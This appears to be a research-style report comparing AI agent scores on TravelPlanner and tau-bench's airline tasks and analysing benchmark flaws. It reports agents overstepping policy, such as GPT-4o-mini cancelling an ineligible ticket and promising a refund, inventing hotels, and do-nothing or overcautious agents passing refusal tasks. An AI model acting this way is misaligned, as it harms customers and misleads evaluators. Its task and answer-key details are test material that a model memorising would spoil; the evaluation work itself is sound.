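| Breakfast | Sunrise Café, $10 | Bread Box, $10 | Corner Bakery, $10 |
| Lunch | Casa Verde (Mexican), $20 | Noodle Bar, $15 | Station Grill, $20 |
| Dinner | Blue Door, $30 | The Orchard, $35 | Hilltop, $30 |
| Attraction | Botanical garden | Air museum | Old mission |
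| Lodging | Adobe Loft, $140 | Adobe Loft, $140 | – |

The flights cost $720, the meals $360 and the apartment $280, for a total of $1,360. Adobe Loft is a whole apartment and allows pets, but its database entry sets a minimum stay of three nights, and the travellers stay only two. The plan meets all four hard constraints and seven of the eight commonsense constraints, so its per-constraint rates are 100% and 87.5%. Because it misses one commonsense constraint, it fails that whole group and counts the same as no plan in the final pass rate.

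Correcting the error can cause another. If the only other suitable apartment costs $165 a night, the total rises to $1,410, and the agent also has to find a cheaper dinner.

Modest error rates on individual rules compound, as they do over the steps of a run. When the information was supplied, GPT-4-Turbo met 80.6% of the commonsense constraints in the test set, but only 15.2% of its plans met all eight.

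### From 0.6% to 63%

In the original experiments, GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests when it gathered its own information, and 4.4% when the researchers supplied it. The other four models passed none when they gathered their own information. A simple program that always took the cheapest option also passed none.

Much of the trouble arose while the agent was gathering information, before it began planning. The reference plans for seven-day trips needed four flight searches, but GPT-4-Turbo saved an average of 0.8 to its notebook. Only about a third of its plans used only items in the database, compared with roughly three quarters when the prompt included the information. Some runs failed because the model entered the wrong date, got no results, and repeated the search with the same date.

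Two later studies tested newer models on the same 1,000 requests, with the models gathering their own information. In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and trained an agent from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi-K2.5 and trained three smaller Qwen models.

| Model | Year of study | Trained on this task? | Final pass rate |
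|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 2024 | No | 0.6% |
| o3 | 2025 | No | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | No | 21.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2026 | No | 11.8% |
| Planner-R1 (32 billion parameters) | 2025 | Yes | 56.9% |
| Wu and colleagues' largest model (7 billion) | 2026 | Yes | 62.8% |

Even these scores come from different conditions. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues added a calculator and removed the notebook, so that search results stayed in the prompt. They also did no prompt engineering, and acknowledge that better prompts might help both GPT-5 and their own agent.

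GPT-5 scored low because its plans often broke the unstated rules. It met every stated requirement in 71.1% of its plans, slightly more than the 66.5% for Wu and colleagues' best model, but it met all eight unstated rules in only 23.4%, against 87.4% for the trained model. According to Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, its typical errors included repeating a restaurant, revisiting a city, booking too few nights, leaving out the return journey and inventing hotels.

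Some of these errors are much more serious than others. A traveller can't stay in an invented hotel, but many would happily eat at the same café twice. The original plan-writing prompt requires only that the details agree with common sense, and its sample itinerary includes the Olive Tree Cafe on two days out of three, so an agent that copied the sample would fail. The final pass rate therefore depends partly on whether the agent guesses the benchmark's unstated conventions.

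Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that initially passed 0.1% of the test requests. They first trained it to imitate 1,198 successful runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which raised its score to 19.7%. They then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 newly generated requests. The model attempted each request eight times, and the training made the more highly rewarded attempts more likely. The reward was the sum of the benchmark's own measures: the two per-constraint scores, the two all-constraint scores and overall success. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score to 62.8%. The 3-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions reached 49.9% and 37.5%.

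A small model can evidently learn to search, keep track of costs and satisfy a dozen rules at once, but it is less certain how far this skill transfers to other work. On seven question-answering benchmarks that use a Wikipedia search tool, the 7B model averaged 41.9% after the imitation stage and 36.7% after the reinforcement learning that produced its best TravelPlanner score. With a coarser reward, which gave no credit for partly satisfying a group of constraints, it averaged 42.9% on the question-answering benchmarks and scored 58.9% on TravelPlanner.

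Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, used the same trained models to examine how information gathering affects planning. One model ran until just before its final step. A second model then received the complete record and had up to four more decisions to search further and submit a plan. At all three model sizes, replacing an imitation-trained planner with a reinforcement-trained one helped more when the reinforcement-trained model had also gathered the information. Testing the planner only on supplied information would miss this dependence.

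GPT-5 and Kimi-K2.5 are no longer the newest models, and their successors may do better than the table shows. A different benchmark, *TREK* (2026), gives some idea of the progress since. GPT-5.6 produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of the benchmark's 533 solvable requests. It rarely made up details such as hotels, inventing nothing in 94.9% of the requests, but it met all of the traveller's explicit and implicit needs in only 50.7%.

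### Giving the constraints to a solver

By 2024, a system built on models no stronger than GPT-4-Turbo had already passed more than 90% of TravelPlanner. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, did not ask the language model to choose flights and hotels. Their system works in three stages:

1. The model turns the request into a list of steps in English, such as "the first journey is on day 0 and the last on day 2".
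2. It turns each step into Python code that looks up the data and states the condition formally.
3. The code calls an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying every condition or proves that none exist.

With Claude 3 Opus as the language model, the system passed 93.9% of the test requests. With GPT-4, adding a step that first summarises each request in a fixed format raised the score from 90.2% to 97.0%. The best score with that step on the smaller validation set of 180 requests was 98.9%. OpenAI's o1-preview passed 10.0% of the same validation requests when it had all the information in its prompt and had to write the plan itself.

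The choice of language model still matters, since replacing Claude 3 Opus with Mistral Large lowered the score to 67.8%. But the language model only translates the problem for the solver, which carries out the search that unaided models fail at. The researchers also wrote three worked examples, along with code for almost all the steps in them. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues therefore distinguish this result from their own in a footnote.

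There is a good case for building travel planners this way. If the code states the request correctly and the solver has enough time, it will find a plan whenever one exists. Only 1.3% of requests exceeded the 30-minute limit, and a typical solution took under 40 seconds. The solver can also identify which conditions make a request impossible, so the model can suggest a change. On 39 impossible requests, the system found a change that suited the simulated traveller 78.6% of the time. A version without the solver did so 25.2% of the time, although it had only one attempt, compared with ten for the full system.

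The method also works with prompts that differ from the ones its designers wrote. When GPT-4o paraphrased all the instructions and examples, the score with GPT-4 fell from 93.3% to 86.7% on the validation set. The system was also tested on four other kinds of planning problem. Given one travel example and a short description of the new problem, it found the best solution in 72% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 4% for an ordinary tool-using agent.

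The main objection to using a solver is that someone has to formalise the task first. Hao and colleagues concede that this takes time. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, add that such methods need a precise and complete model of the constraints, and that users often have to revise requests the solver can't satisfy. The complaint about revising requests is weaker, because a traveller whose budget is too small has to do that anyway, and the solver at least identifies the conflict. The need for a complete model is more serious, because a solver enforces only the conditions somebody has written down. TravelPlanner has thirteen known types of constraint, but real travellers have preferences they never mention.

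### Checking the plan inside the harness

Other systems leave the choices to a language model but have the harness check them. Yuan and colleagues divide a trip into transport, meals, attractions and lodging. A model proposes options for each, and the harness tests whether they fit together. If the combination exceeds the budget, for example, the harness records a failure and prompts the model for new options.

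This system passed 91.7% of the validation requests when it gathered its own information and 94.4% when it received it in advance. An ordinary agent loop in the same study passed 1.1% and 6.7% in the same two settings. With GPT-3.5 as the model, the system still passed 76.1%. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored zero in the original benchmark's two-stage mode, so most of the gain must come from the harness. *TriFlow* (2025) reports a similar 91.1% for GPT-4o in a harness that allows up to eight rounds of correction.

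Milder forms of help also change the task. In *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026), separate agents plan the days in parallel while a program rejects any choice that would break the budget or repeat a venue. An 8-billion-parameter model trained for this arrangement passed 52.65% of the test requests. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) turns the itinerary into a form that the agent completes one field at a time, and always shows the money spent and remaining, so the agent never has to add up the costs.

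| Version of the task | What the language model does | What the score mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, no special training | Searches, keeps records and writes the plan | Tool use and planning together, including guesses about unstated rules |
| Two-stage, after training on the rules | The same, after practice rewarded by the scoring rules | How well a model can learn this task |
| Sole planning | Writes a plan from supplied information, for cities already chosen | Combining known facts under constraints |
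| Solver | Translates the request into formal conditions | Accuracy of translation |
| Checks in the harness | Proposes options and replaces rejected ones | The model's proposals and the harness's corrections together |

Ranking all these scores together would suggest that GPT-3.5 plans better than GPT-5. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) still reports the two modes separately, and it describes a direct comparison between its multi-agent system and single-agent systems as inappropriate.

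The highest scores also come from different sets of requests. Yuan and colleagues used the 180 validation requests, as did *TriFlow*. On that set, a score of 91.7% has a 95% Wilson interval of about 87% to 95%, which is too wide to rank the best systems. Yuan and colleagues reported a 6.7-point lead over their own rerun of the solver, which scored 85%. Hao and colleagues had reported 93.3% for the solver on the same requests, even without the added formatting step.

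## Changing and cancelling flights for a customer: τ-bench airline

Yao and colleagues at the customer service company Sierra built τ-bench in 2024 to test agents on customer service for an online shop and an airline. An airline's service agent has to find out what the customer wants, refuse requests that break the airline's rules, and make changes that may be hard to undo. By contrast, a TravelPlanner agent receives the whole request at once, and its itinerary doesn't change any bookings. The best agents of the time scored far lower on τ-bench's airline tasks than on its shop tasks.

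### A booking from start to finish

The airline's database contains artificial records of 500 users, 300 flights between 20 US cities and 2,000 reservations. The time is always 15:00 on 15 May 2024. For each flight and date, the database lists a status and, if the flight is open for booking, the free seats and prices in basic economy, economy and business. The agent can access these records only through tools.

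| What the tools do | Tools |
|---|---|
| Change the database (6) | Book a trip; cancel a trip; change its flights or cabin; change its passengers; change its bags; issue a compensation certificate |
| Read the database (5) | Look up a user; look up a reservation; list airports; search direct flights; search one-stop flights |
| Neither (2) | Calculate; transfer the customer to a human |

A second language model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, plays the customer. Its instructions, which are hidden from the agent, specify who the customer is, what they want and how they would choose between alternatives. It is given the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. The run ends when the simulated customer writes a stop marker or the agent reaches 30 actions, whichever comes first.

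In one of the 50 tasks, a customer named Mia Li wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on 20 May. She wants the cheapest economy seat on a flight leaving at 11:00 or later. She prefers a direct flight but will accept one stop. She has three bags and doesn't want insurance. She would like to pay with her two travel certificates, but if the airline accepts only one, she will use the larger and put the rest on the card ending in 7447. Her instructions also tell her not to volunteer information.

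GPT-4o completed this task in a run that Yao and colleagues print in full. It asked for the customer's user ID and trip details, then found two direct flights, leaving at 01:00 and 06:00. She said they were too early, which she had not mentioned before the agent offered them. The agent then searched for one-stop routes and found four. Two left late enough, at $255 and $261, and she chose the cheaper one. The agent explained that she could use only one certificate, proposed charging $250 to the certificate and $5 to the card, and made the booking after she agreed.

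### Which rules the tools enforce

The agent's prompt contains the airline's written policy, and the tools enforce only part of it. A booking that uses a payment method missing from the customer's profile returns an error, for example. But nothing checks whether the agent has worked out the baggage charge correctly. Each extra bag costs $50, and the number of free bags per passenger depends on the customer's membership and the cabin:

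| Membership | Basic economy | Economy | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Silver | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gold | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Mia Li is a gold member flying economy, so her three bags are free. The agent correctly entered `total_baggages=3` and `nonfree_baggages=0`. An agent that treated her as a regular member would have entered two paid bags and overcharged her by $100. The booking tool would have accepted the call, because the agent decides how many bags to charge for. To work out that number, the agent has to combine her membership from the user record, the cabin from the conversation and the allowance from the policy.

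The runs that OpenRouter (2026) published in *τ²-Bench: Airline* include more examples of enforced rules. The company passes users' requests to models on many hosts and continuously tests those models on a later version of the benchmark.

| Rule | If the agent breaks it |
|---|---|
| Payment methods must be in the customer's profile | The tool returns an error |
| Payments must add up to the price | The tool returns an error |
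| The number of passengers on a reservation must stay the same | The tool returns an error |
| Free bags depend on membership and cabin | The tool accepts the call |
| Basic economy flights are fixed; other trips must keep their origin, destination and type | The tool accepts the call |
| A cancellation must meet certain conditions | The tool accepts the call |
| The customer must agree before any change | The tool accepts the call |

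When a tool returns an error, the agent can correct itself, but not every agent does. In one of OpenRouter's runs, GPT-4o-mini submitted a booking whose payments didn't add up, then repeated the same call dozens of times until it reached the step limit. When the tool accepts a forbidden change, the agent has even less sign of its mistake, because the result looks like that of any successful call.

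Yao and colleagues tested how much the policy matters by removing it from the prompt. GPT-4o's success rate on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. On the retail tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense, it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate on the airline tasks fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, so it had probably made little use of the policy.

### The basic economy ticket

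Another customer in the paper has a basic economy ticket to Los Angeles and wants to fly to San Francisco on the same day instead. If the airline can't change the ticket, she wants the agent to cancel it and book a new one. The policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights or to the destination of any reservation, but the tool would still make the change if the agent called it.

Cancelling is a separate question, with its own conditions:

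- If the customer has already flown part of the trip, the agent must transfer her to a human.
- Otherwise, the agent may cancel any trip within 24 hours of booking, or any trip whose flight the airline has cancelled.
- It may cancel a business-class trip at any time.
- It may cancel an economy or basic economy trip after 24 hours only if the customer bought insurance and has a health or weather reason.

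According to the reservation record, she booked at 18:00 on 14 May, 21 hours before the benchmark's fixed time, so the agent may cancel. It refuses the change, explains that it can cancel the ticket and book a new one, and asks whether she wants that. In the printed conversation, she settles for cancelling without rebooking.

If she had booked four hours earlier and without insurance, the agent would have had to refuse both requests and leave the database unchanged. OpenRouter describes a task like this, in which a customer wants to cancel an uninsured basic economy trip more than 24 hours after booking it. In one run, GPT-4o-mini looked up the reservation, cancelled it anyway and promised a refund of $208. In another, it cited the 24-hour rule and refused.

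### Two checks, multiplied

The reward for a run is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor, $r_{\text{action}}$, is 1 if the agent's final database is identical to the one produced by the database-changing calls in the answer key. As OpenRouter explains, the scoring program runs those calls on a fresh copy of the database, then compares its hash (a short fingerprint of the data) with the hash of the agent's final database.

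The second factor, $r_{\text{output}}$, is 1 if the agent's messages contain every fact the customer needed. Many tasks require no such facts. In one task that does, the customer wants to downgrade five business-class reservations to economy and learn how much this saves. GPT-4o-mini made all five changes correctly but added up only some of the fares, and reported a saving of $14,965 instead of $23,553. It scored zero for the task, which is strict but defensible, since a customer might well act on the wrong figure. But the check is only a text search, so an agent that gave the unrounded $23,552.50 would also have failed.

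### Why each task has one permitted outcome

Comparing databases works only if a single final database is correct. The policy rules out some outcomes, and the simulated user's instructions have to rule out all but one of the rest. Mia Li, for example, has two credit cards on file. If her instructions hadn't named one, the simulated user might have chosen the first card in one run and the second in the next, and an agent that followed the user's choice both times would have failed one of the two runs.

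To remove such ambiguities, Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, studied the conversation and revised the wording, repeating this until they were satisfied that only one outcome was possible. For the shop, they also ran each task more than 40 times and inspected those that the agent rarely or never solved. They could build answer keys by copying and editing an agent's actions, which was easier than writing them from scratch. They acknowledge that tuning the instructions with one agent may have introduced some bias.

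The method also depends on a policy without gaps. The airline's policy lets basic economy customers change their cabin and economy customers change their flights. Anthropic observed Claude Opus 4.5 combining these rules by upgrading customers to economy and then changing their flights. These runs failed because the answer keys listed refusal as the correct response, although the agent had broken no written rule. Princeton HAL, which runs leaderboards for agents, counts 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as having known issues, and policy gaps are only one source of them.

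### What a full score leaves open

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful run. For example, an agent could earn it without getting the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires.

In a smaller example, from Mia Li's booking, the agent told her that the limit of one certificate existed "for safety reasons". The policy gives that reason for a different rule, that payment methods must already be in the customer's profile. It also forbids the agent from supplying information of its own. The mistake did no harm, but the reward would have been the same if it had misled her.

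An agent can pass a refusal task by doing nothing, so these tasks inflate the scores of overcautious models, as OpenRouter points out. They may also explain why, in the 2024 results, the open-weight model Mixtral 8x22B solved 31.6% of the airline tasks, almost as many as GPT-4o, but only 17.7% of the shop tasks, compared with GPT-4o's 61.2%.

*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), which includes flights among its 11 kinds of service, passes a conversation only if the agent made every tool call in the reference, with the right arguments and identical results. An agent that skipped a required lookup and guessed correctly would fail, even if it reached the right final state. But the rule doesn't penalize extra calls, so an agent that made all the reference calls and then booked a second, unwanted flight could still pass. τ-bench's comparison of final states would catch the extra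 booking. Neither rule tests whether the customer agreed. To test that, Yao and colleagues suggest having a language model check particular policy rules.

### The 2024 scores and the later versions

GPT-4o had the highest airline score in the original paper, at 35.2%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 34.7%. With 50 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval around GPT-4o's score runs from about 23% to 49%, so the ranking of the leading models was uncertain.

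Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score on the benchmark's code page when it was added, at 46.0%. Its pass^4 (success in all four runs) was 22.5%. If every task had been equally hard for the model, pass^4 would have been about 4% (0.46⁴), so the model was much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

Sierra has since released two major updates, dated 10 June 2025 and 18 March 2026 on the personal page of Barres, one of the maintainers. The first, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, so the agent must guide the customer through troubleshooting as well as act itself. It also introduced a program that assembles tasks from small verifiable parts, and tied the simulated user more closely to what it could observe and do. The airline domain changed much less. The code page lists code fixes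 and the new telecom domain, and Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *SABER* that the problems they found in the original airline and shop tasks were still there. The airline score still required both a correct database and the necessary information in the agent's messages (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026).

The 2026 release, τ³-bench, added voice calls and a banking domain in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. According to Sierra's announcement, GPT-5.2 solved about 25% of the banking tasks, and 40% when given exactly the documents it needed. On the voice tasks, agents scored between 26% and 38% with realistic noise, accents and interruptions, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before answering.

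The important change for the airline was a set of corrections to existing tasks, many of them from outside audits. Scores from before and after March 2026 therefore don't measure quite the same thing, even though the number of tasks hasn't changed. *Prefix Executability* (2026) used version 1.0.1 of τ³-bench and found 50 airline tasks in the benchmark's standard set. Sierra's newest environment, *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), moves further from the original design by having the model under test build a customer service agent, sometimes from an inherited codebase or with a faulty set of tools. Six of its 53 tasks concern the airline.

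### Airline scores now

OpenRouter's snapshot from 3 December 2026 is the most recent large set of airline results. GPT-5.1 scored highest with 80.0%, followed by the open-weight Qwen3.5 397B with 79.5%. Every run used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the simulated user and had a limit of 200 steps. OpenRouter labels the test τ²-bench, but the field in its data is named `tau_bench_verified_airline`, which suggests a corrected set of tasks.

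Other published scores were measured under different conditions. GPT-5 scored 58.0% on τ²-bench, with one run per task, in Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmark programs associated with the UK's AI Security Institute. Inspect Evals also lists the benchmark maintainers' score for GPT-5, which is 62.5% from four runs per task with a limit of 100 messages. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on both the original τ²-bench tasks and a version with its own corrections.

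| Agent and tester | Score | Tasks | Simulated user | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Yao and colleagues | 35.2% | τ-bench | GPT-4 | At least 3 runs; 30 actions |
| GPT-5, Cuadron and colleagues | 45.3% | τ-bench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 runs; 30 turns |
| GPT-5, Inspect Evals | 58.0% | τ²-bench | GPT-4.1 | 1 run; no message limit |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic | 70.1% | τ²-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | Extra instructions on known failures |
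| Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic | 87.8% | τ²-bench, corrected by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | Extra instructions on known failures |
| GPT-5.1, OpenRouter | 80.0% | τ²-bench, possibly corrected | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Runs from the past 90 days; 200 steps |

Agents have clearly improved since 2024, but the table can't show by how much. GPT-5 alone has scores 13 points apart, because the simulated user, the limits and the version all differ.

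Even under fixed conditions, the airline tasks no longer separate strong models well. With 50 tasks, the confidence interval around a score of 80% runs from about 67% to 89%, a range that includes roughly the top two-thirds of the 141 entries on OpenRouter's leaderboard. The most expensive entry cost $2.91 per task and scored 72.7%, while the small model MiMo-V2.6-Flash cost $0.015 per task and scored 77.9%. OpenRouter chose the benchmark to compare the hosts that serve a model, not to measure how capable the models are. Anthropic advised against using the τ²-bench airline section to compare models, because the section's policy has gaps.

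### Which mistakes decide a run

An agent typically makes many more lookups than changes. Cuadron and colleagues found that database-changing actions made up only 14–18% of steps, and asked whether mistakes in them matter more. For each of three models, they compared 297 airline runs with successful reference runs of the same tasks. They counted two differences: $d_{\text{mut}}$, the difference in the number of database-changing actions, and $d_{\text{non}}$, the difference in the number of other actions. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each difference relates to the probability of success $P$:

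$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d_{\text{mut}} + \beta_2 d_{\text{non}}$$

The odds of success are $P/(1-P)$. Each additional mismatch multiplies these odds by $e^{\beta_1}$ or $e^{\beta_2}$, which are called odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect.

| Model | Database-changing mismatch | Other mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.09 | 0.89 |
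| GPT-5 | 0.13 | 0.96 (could be chance) |

With Claude Sonnet 4, each additional mismatch in a database-changing action cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for a read-only action. The paper's abstract gives the 96% figure for the shop, but its results table lists it under the airline. If a run with no mismatches has an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1, one database-changing mismatch would reduce that chance to about 14%, while one read-only mismatch, such as an extra search, would reduce it to about 76%.

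Much of this difference follows from how τ-bench scores a run. The reward depends on the final database, which a search can't alter. An extra search can do harm only indirectly, by using up steps or filling the prompt with distracting text, or it may just be a sign that the agent is lost. An extra cancellation or a missing booking almost always produces a database that doesn't match the answer key. A regression on any benchmark that scores the final state should find something similar, whatever the agents are like.

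The scoring rule doesn't determine the size of the effect. If runs with a database-changing mismatch never passed, the odds ratio would be close to zero everywhere. In the shop it was 0.35 for GPT-5 and 0.45 for Qwen3-Thinking, so a fair number of runs there must have passed despite a mismatch. This could happen, for example, if the tool rejected the extra call or a later call overwrote its change.

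The measure also misses a common kind of error, because it compares only the number of actions with the reference run. An agent that cancels the wrong reservation has a mismatch of zero if the reference run also made one cancellation. When Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed runs by GPT-4o in the shop, about 55% involved a wrong argument in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer. Conversely, an agent that gives up before booking has a mismatch of one, although it took no risky action. The regression therefore doesn't show how dangerous each change an agent makes is.

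The practical conclusion is still sensible, because an unwanted cancellation at a real airline does more damage than an unnecessary search. That is partly why final-state scoring was a reasonable choice. But the regression result largely follows from that choice. Changing how agents handle these actions and seeing whether they do better would provide better evidence.

In Cuadron and colleagues' system, a second model intercepts each database-changing call, describes it in plain language and asks the simulated user to confirm it. The system also reminds the agent of the relevant rules before such a call and trims old material from the prompt. On the original airline tasks, the success rate rose from 49.3% to 63.3% for Qwen3-Thinking, from 45.3% to 62.6% for GPT-5, and from 51.3% to 56.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On a corrected set of tasks, Qwen3-Thinking solved 58.0% with trimming alone, 68.0%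 with reminders added, 68.7% with confirmation added instead, and 78.7% with all three.

These gains are large, and confirmation interrupts only about one turn in six. Part of the benefit probably comes from enforcing the policy, which already requires agents to get the customer's agreement before every change. Confirmation also gives the agent another chance to hear from the simulated user, who knows exactly what the customer wants. The experiments did not test the same reminders before searches, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on placing them before actions that change the database.

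## Errors found in the airline benchmark

In 19 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the correct final database is identical to the initial one. Typically the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the booking unchanged. An agent that ends the run without opening a record or answering the customer passes all 19.

### An agent that does nothing

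In 2025, Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that does nothing. It scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. GPT-4o, the best airline agent in the original paper, had scored 35.2% on the airline tasks. Kang, one of the researchers, adds in the talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (2025) that the do-nothing agent also beat OpenAI's o3-mini.

The do-nothing agent looks even better on repeated runs. It behaves the same way every time, so its pass^k is 38% for any number of runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* reports an average pass^5 of 20.8% on the same 50 tasks for 13 agents, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

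Zhu and colleagues describe a 38% overestimate, but that figure applies only to an agent with no ability. For a working agent, a refusal task is a fair test of whether it gives in to a customer. The flaw is that the final database is the same whether the agent checked the ticket and declined or never looked at it. Reporting separate success rates for tasks that need a change and tasks that need a refusal would help. Where a benchmark publishes only a combined rate, 38% is a more sensible baseline than zero.

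Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that sends the customer the whole database. It passes the same refusal tasks, plus a few in which the agent's messages must also contain some fact. If the required text is just "4", almost any long message will contain it. This agent scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the shop tasks. Sending the database gained it one airline task and about four shop tasks, so this weakness matters much less than letting agents pass by leaving the database unchanged.

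The same paper proposes remedies in a general checklist for benchmark designers. The required facts should be too complex to guess, and the check should reject a reply that lists every possible answer. The correct end state should be too complex for a trivial action to produce. Designers should also publish the score of a trivial agent, which the original τ-bench paper did not do. According to the paper's code repository, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, τ-bench has been patched so that a do-nothing agent no longer scores as high as 38%.

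The advice about complex end states is hard to apply to refusals, because a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged. Scoring a refusal requires other evidence that the agent did its job, such as a record that it looked up the reservation or a message giving the right reason. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which tests several scoring methods on τ²-bench, notes that many tasks still call for a refusal and identifies these as the tasks on which outcome-based and behaviour-based scores diverge.

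### Wrong answers in the answer key

Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench credit for a verified answer key, citing the manual checks its designers had described. A team at Princeton and another at Amazon later examined the tasks in detail and found errors in about half of the airline section.

Princeton HAL excludes 24 of the 50 airline tasks from its main results. It gives four kinds of reason: the key contains wrong values, the key contradicts the policy, the task description is ambiguous, or the task refers to past dates that make the requested action impossible. The log analysis paper, from the same group, counts 25 faulty tasks and sorts them into three categories:

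| Fault | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The key contradicts the policy | 9 | It cancels a trip that doesn't qualify for cancellation; it changes a reservation's destination |
| The simulated user's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | They don't say which reservation to cancel, or how to pay |
| The database, a tool or the grading is wrong | 8 | A date of birth differs between the key and the customer's record; the cabin upgrade tool changes only the price |

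The Princeton researchers first looked for tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. They drew on these patterns to write instructions for two judging models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judge was to attribute a failed run to the benchmark only if the agent had followed the written policy, reasonably met the customer's requests, and failed because of a fault in the answer key or the task. The researchers then checked every task by hand.

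GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. Between them they missed very few of the faulty tasks, but the researchers checked the flags manually and judged about a third of GPT-5's and a quarter of Claude's to be false alarms.

Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon had already audited the same tasks, but the Princeton team learned of this only after finishing its own analysis. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, and Princeton had flagged 20 of those among its 25. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. This is good evidence that the benchmark had serious faults, though the exact number depends on how generously one reads ambiguous instructions.

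The judges' instructions covered only failed runs, so the judges could find tasks that wrongly failed an agent but not tasks that wrongly passed one. Removing the faulty tasks therefore mainly corrects wrongful failures and does little to fix the do-nothing problem.

### A certificate that the policy forbids

One of the wrong answer keys that Cuadron and colleagues print is for a task in which a customer's flight is delayed, but the customer doesn't want to change or cancel the reservation. The policy allows the agent to issue a travel certificate as compensation for a delay only after changing or cancelling the reservation. The agent should therefore confirm the facts and offer no compensation, but the answer key requires it to look up the customer and issue a $150 certificate.

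The required end state therefore includes the certificate. The table shows the results for three possible agents:

| What the agent does | Original key | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the booking and declines to pay | Fail | Pass |
| Issues the $150 certificate | Pass | Fail |
| Nothing | Fail | Pass |

Under the original key, an agent passes if it breaks the policy and fails if it follows it. The corrected key reverses both results, but it also creates another task that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Cuadron and colleagues corrected a second task with the same mistake, where the key required the agent to issue a $50 certificate to a customer who was keeping the flight.

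In four tasks, the correction instead added a booking, a flight change or a cancellation to an answer key that originally made no change to the database. By the Amazon team's reading, an agent that did nothing had been passing those tasks even though the customer was entitled to some help.

### Repairing the tasks

Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every task by hand and released the corrected benchmark as τ-Bench Verified. Their list of airline corrections has 24 entries. Some replace a wrong value in a task's answer key. For example, one key included a charge for two bags that should have been free, and another had the wrong passengers on two bookings.

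Other corrections add acceptable outcomes to several answer keys that had allowed only one, even though the policy and the customer's wishes permitted more. In one task the customer may now end up with zero, three, six or nine bags, and in another the agent may choose either of two flight combinations that count as second cheapest. This departs from the original design, which relied on the simulated user's instructions to rule out every outcome but one. The team also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions lacked sufficient detail, and added more.

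A few of the listed changes would not affect a score based on the final database, because they remove searches or calculations from the key, which don't alter the database.

At least one correction may have introduced a new error. In this task, a customer says that the airline has already approved a cancellation by phone. The reservation was left unchanged in the original answer key but is cancelled in the new one. The policy's conditions for cancelling do not include an unconfirmed report of a phone call, so the original key was right unless the reservation qualified for some other reason.

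Anthropic made its own corrections to the airline section of τ²-bench and submitted them to the benchmark's maintainers. Counting Sierra's official corrections of March 2026, at least three corrected versions of the airline tasks now exist besides the original.

### The same agents before and after

Anthropic and Cuadron et al. each ran the same models on the original and corrected tasks. The Amazon figures are averages over three runs, without the safeguards the team also tested.

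| Agent | Who made the corrections | Original tasks | Corrected tasks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Cuadron and colleagues | 45.3% | 78.9% | 33.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Cuadron and colleagues | 51.3% | 72.1% | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Cuadron and colleagues | 49.3% | 58.5% | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 63.0% | 77.9% | 14.9 |
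| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 70.0% | 77.4% | 7.4 |

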